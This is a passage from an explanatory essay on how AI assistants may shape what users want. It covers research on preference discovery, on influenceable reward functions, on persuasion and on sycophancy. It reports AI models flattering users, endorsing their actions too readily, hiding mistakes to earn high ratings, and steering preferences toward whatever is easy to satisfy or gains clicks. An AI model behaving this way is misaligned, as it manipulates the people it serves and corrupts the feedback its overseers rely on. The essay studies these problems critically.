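In one version, the first 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) carry no penalty, and each further token subtracts 0.001 points, up to a maximum of one point. A 650-token reply that uncovers "pet" and "set indoors" scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. The question "What sort of animal would you like?" uncovers nothing and scores zero.

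The hidden wishes came from real stories, articles and drawings. A language model listed the features of each work, then made the list vaguer step by step, and the simulated user started with the vaguest version. Kim and colleagues used these simulated users to train two small language models, Llama and Qwen. They compared the trained models with the same models without this training, the same models instructed to help users discover their wishes, and CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions. The table shows the percentage of hidden wishes each model uncovered in five turns, excluding wishes that all or none of the models uncovered.

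| | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, best alternative | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, best DiscoverLLM version | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, best alternative | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, best DiscoverLLM version | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

The gains are modest and uneven, and picking the best of several trained versions in each column makes the method look a little better than it is. CollabLLM uncovered fewer wishes than untrained Llama on all three tasks, because the simulated users couldn't answer its questions. That result is partly due to the simulation's design, since the researchers had decided in advance that open questions would fail.

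In a further test, 75 people each wrote a story, a poem or an essay with one of three assistants, all based on Qwen. Of those who used the DiscoverLLM version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the groups were the same size, these figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so DiscoverLLM's advantage over the untrained model was one person. However, DiscoverLLM users reached high satisfaction earlier in the conversation. Some complained of overwhelming or standardised options, while others said the assistant "knew my needs".

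A user might say the same of an assistant that had created the need. This can't happen in the simulation, because the wish for a cat is in the tree from the start and stories about dogs can't change it. A real person who asks for a story about an animal may read a good one about a dog and decide that she wants hers to be about a dog. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people have no initial direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want. They also found that only four of the 75 participants clearly reversed an earlier wish, for instance by asking for rhyme after asking for free verse. This supports their assumption that wishes only become more specific, but people who had merely accepted the assistant's suggestions would also have had little reason to reverse themselves.

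### Staring at the search box

Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 young adults for *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*. All of them spent at least half an hour a day on Xiaohongshu or Douyin, two Chinese apps that recommend posts and videos. All 12 complained that their feeds were repetitive, and nine had wanted something different without being able to say what. Most kept scrolling. One of the four who had tried searching said, "I literally don't know what to type".

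Xie and Qi then gave 28 other people feeds in which about 80% of the posts came from two or three categories. Half used an assistant that spoke first. It might say that their feed was 75% food and fashion and that they tended to pause on travel posts, and then offer a few options to click, including a surprise. The other half used an assistant with the same AI model that only displayed "How can I help you?" and waited.

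People with the talkative assistant looked at an average of 7.4 categories in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 for people with the silent one. Seven of the 14 people with the silent assistant hadn't opened the chat after five minutes, and four of them said they didn't know what to say. The two groups felt about equally in control.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the options mattered more than the remark about the feed. People saw more categories partly because the talkative assistant showed them new posts after they clicked. But the other group's silence is hard to explain on the expression view.

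One participant went from being bored to "oh, I'm interested in photography now?" in about two minutes. The assistant may have uncovered a neglected interest or started a new one. Another participant hadn't noticed pausing on outdoor posts until the assistant pointed it out. The people who approached a snake more boldly after hearing a false heartbeat were also responding to information about themselves from a machine, but that information was false. Xie and Qi could test whether the assistant's remarks create interests by telling some users that they had paused on outdoor posts when they hadn't. If these users became as keen on hiking as those who really had paused, the remark would be creating the interest.

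### Satisfying a wish one has helped to create

Companies can't easily tell whether an assistant uncovered a wish the user already had or created a new one, but they can ask whether the user is satisfied. If they train the assistant on the answers, they reward it for satisfying any wish, including one it encouraged because it was easy to satisfy, even if nobody intends this.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, and it learned that soothing people's worries about their health works better than encouraging them to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this when she asked for help.

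Most training methods assume one fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues model a reward function that can change with the person's state of mind. They write the reward for action a in situation s roughly as R_θ(s, a), where θ is that state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and feelings. The system's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so developers have to decide which θ to use when scoring those actions.

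In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He dislikes them at first, and the first one costs him 100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gains 100 points from each one after that. Suppose that leaving him alone is always worth zero. Over three rounds, the totals are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Conspiracy theories every time | Leaving Bob alone |
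|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

With momentary preferences, the total over n rounds is 100(n − 2), so converting Bob is worthwhile from the third round onwards. Carroll and colleagues think that systems that learn from clicks come close to scoring by momentary preferences. They compare RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. An answer that flatters a rater or hides its mistakes can therefore be rated highly.

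Scoring by Bob's original preferences protects him here, but it can also trap people. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record what he wants, the system will pull him back to those beliefs whenever he has doubts. Another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

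The numbers in Bob's case could be exactly the same for a child who is afraid of water and might be given swimming lessons. Most people would want the child to have the lessons, even if they think Bob's original preferences are the ones that count. Carroll and colleagues make this point with different examples, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable.

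Developers could limit how far ahead a system plans. A system that considers only the next moment won't do something Bob initially dislikes for the sake of later gains. But it will still serve clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. A stricter rule would allow a system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. This rule would protect Bob, but it would also stop a system from helping the child learn to swim.

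Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either encourages bad influence or forbids too much. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved the problem in theory.

### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and ask which changes developers should allow. On their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, subject to five conditions:

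- Her immediate wants, goals and values shouldn't come into too much conflict.
- She should approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast because of the system.
- Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To apply the limit on how far preferences move, developers compare the preferences a person is likely to have with the system to those she would have had under some baseline. Suppose Hanna gives pay 60% of the weight when she first asks an assistant about her two job offers. A month later she gives pay 30%, but without the assistant she would have given it 55%. The difference is 25 percentage points, so a limit of 10 points would rule out the assistant's behavior.

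Alice's assistant could fail this condition even though it passes the test of looking back. Developers can't observe what Hanna would have wanted without help, but they could estimate this for a group by giving the assistant to some people and not others. They also need a sensible baseline, which Kanwal and Tran suggest might be a human tutor in education. For the second traveller, the alternative to an assistant may be an airline's website that shows the saving in large red type, which isn't neutral.

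Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits. Their proposal is most useful as a list of decisions developers make anyway, perhaps without noticing.

### How much assistants move people

In the experiments closest to the essay writer's situation, people wrote with an AI. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published a study in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their opinions leaned that way too. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Participants could reject any suggestion, so the ones they kept presumably felt like their own choices.

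Assistants can also influence people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a company that relied on ratings would have kept the sycophantic model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

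In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rate it again. AI models shifted people's ratings by about 13 points compared with a chat about something neutral, while elite debaters shifted them by about 8. When the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as debaters who had practised against it, it lost its advantage over them. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

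When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is fairly reassuring about a single conversation on politics. It is less reassuring for a traveller who buys her ticket the same evening, or for the students who stopped liking their funny posters only after taking them home. But Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to change people's minds, and an assistant meant to help with a holiday may have a much smaller effect.

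### The developers' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to consider the intention behind a request as well as its wording, and to ask for clarification when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. It also told them not to flatter users or steer them to serve the models' own agenda.

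Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models separates what a person wants right now from the deeper goal behind it. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants a program that works, so Claude should mention other bugs it finds. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to give weight to their long-term well-being. It accepts people relying on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection, and it treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

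Suppose Alice asked for help with her diet and now wants a burger. Under either document, the assistant could reasonably remind her of her earlier request and then let her decide. Anthropic's explicit concern for long-term well-being gives its model somewhat more reason to bring it up. Neither company offers a general rule for whether to follow Alice's earlier wish or her current one if the assistant itself changed her mind.

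Looking for a deeper goal works well when the user has one, as the person with the bug does, but less well when someone has two free weeks and no idea where to go. A ban on hidden agendas also doesn't cover influence that has no agenda behind it. An assistant may suggest three beach holidays only because earlier users rated beaches highly. It has nothing to disclose, but the user may still come home believing that she has always preferred beaches.

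### Endorsement, disclosure and the chance to turn back

A person may endorse her new wish on reflection even if the assistant hasn't helped her. Alice and Bob would both endorse theirs, and people are quick to defend a choice they believe is their own, as the raters did when Wu showed them the answer they had rejected. Asking the earlier Alice would reveal the problem, but the child who is afraid of water would fail the same test, and the second traveller had no earlier view to consult. Appealing to a person's idealised preference may not settle the question either, because she may have more than one.

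Disclosure seems easier to check, since a company can announce that its assistant is an AI or that its suggestions lean one way. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the biased suggestions, either before or after they wrote, and those participants' opinions shifted anyway. Disclosure still lets people decide not to use the assistant, but it doesn't help those who do use it to remove its influence.

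The ability to reverse course protects people only as long as they want to use it. Bob can stop reading conspiracy theories whenever he likes, but he no longer wants to. Carroll and colleagues add that updating the system with his latest preferences may not help him, because he will ask for more of the same. Reversibility can also be too strict a test, since an assistant may give excellent help with a decision that can't be undone, such as whether to have a child.

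Developers could learn more by giving people different starting points, the same check that helps distinguish discovered prices from constructed ones. A travel assistant could show half of its users quiet islands first and the other half big cities. If each group mostly books what it saw first, the assistant is strongly influencing their choices, even if everyone is satisfied. The comparison can't identify which individuals were swayed. Few people would mind being swayed about the tone of an essay, but if someone is thinking of leaving her job, the assistant could test her individually by describing the same options a week later in a different order and seeing whether she still wants to leave.
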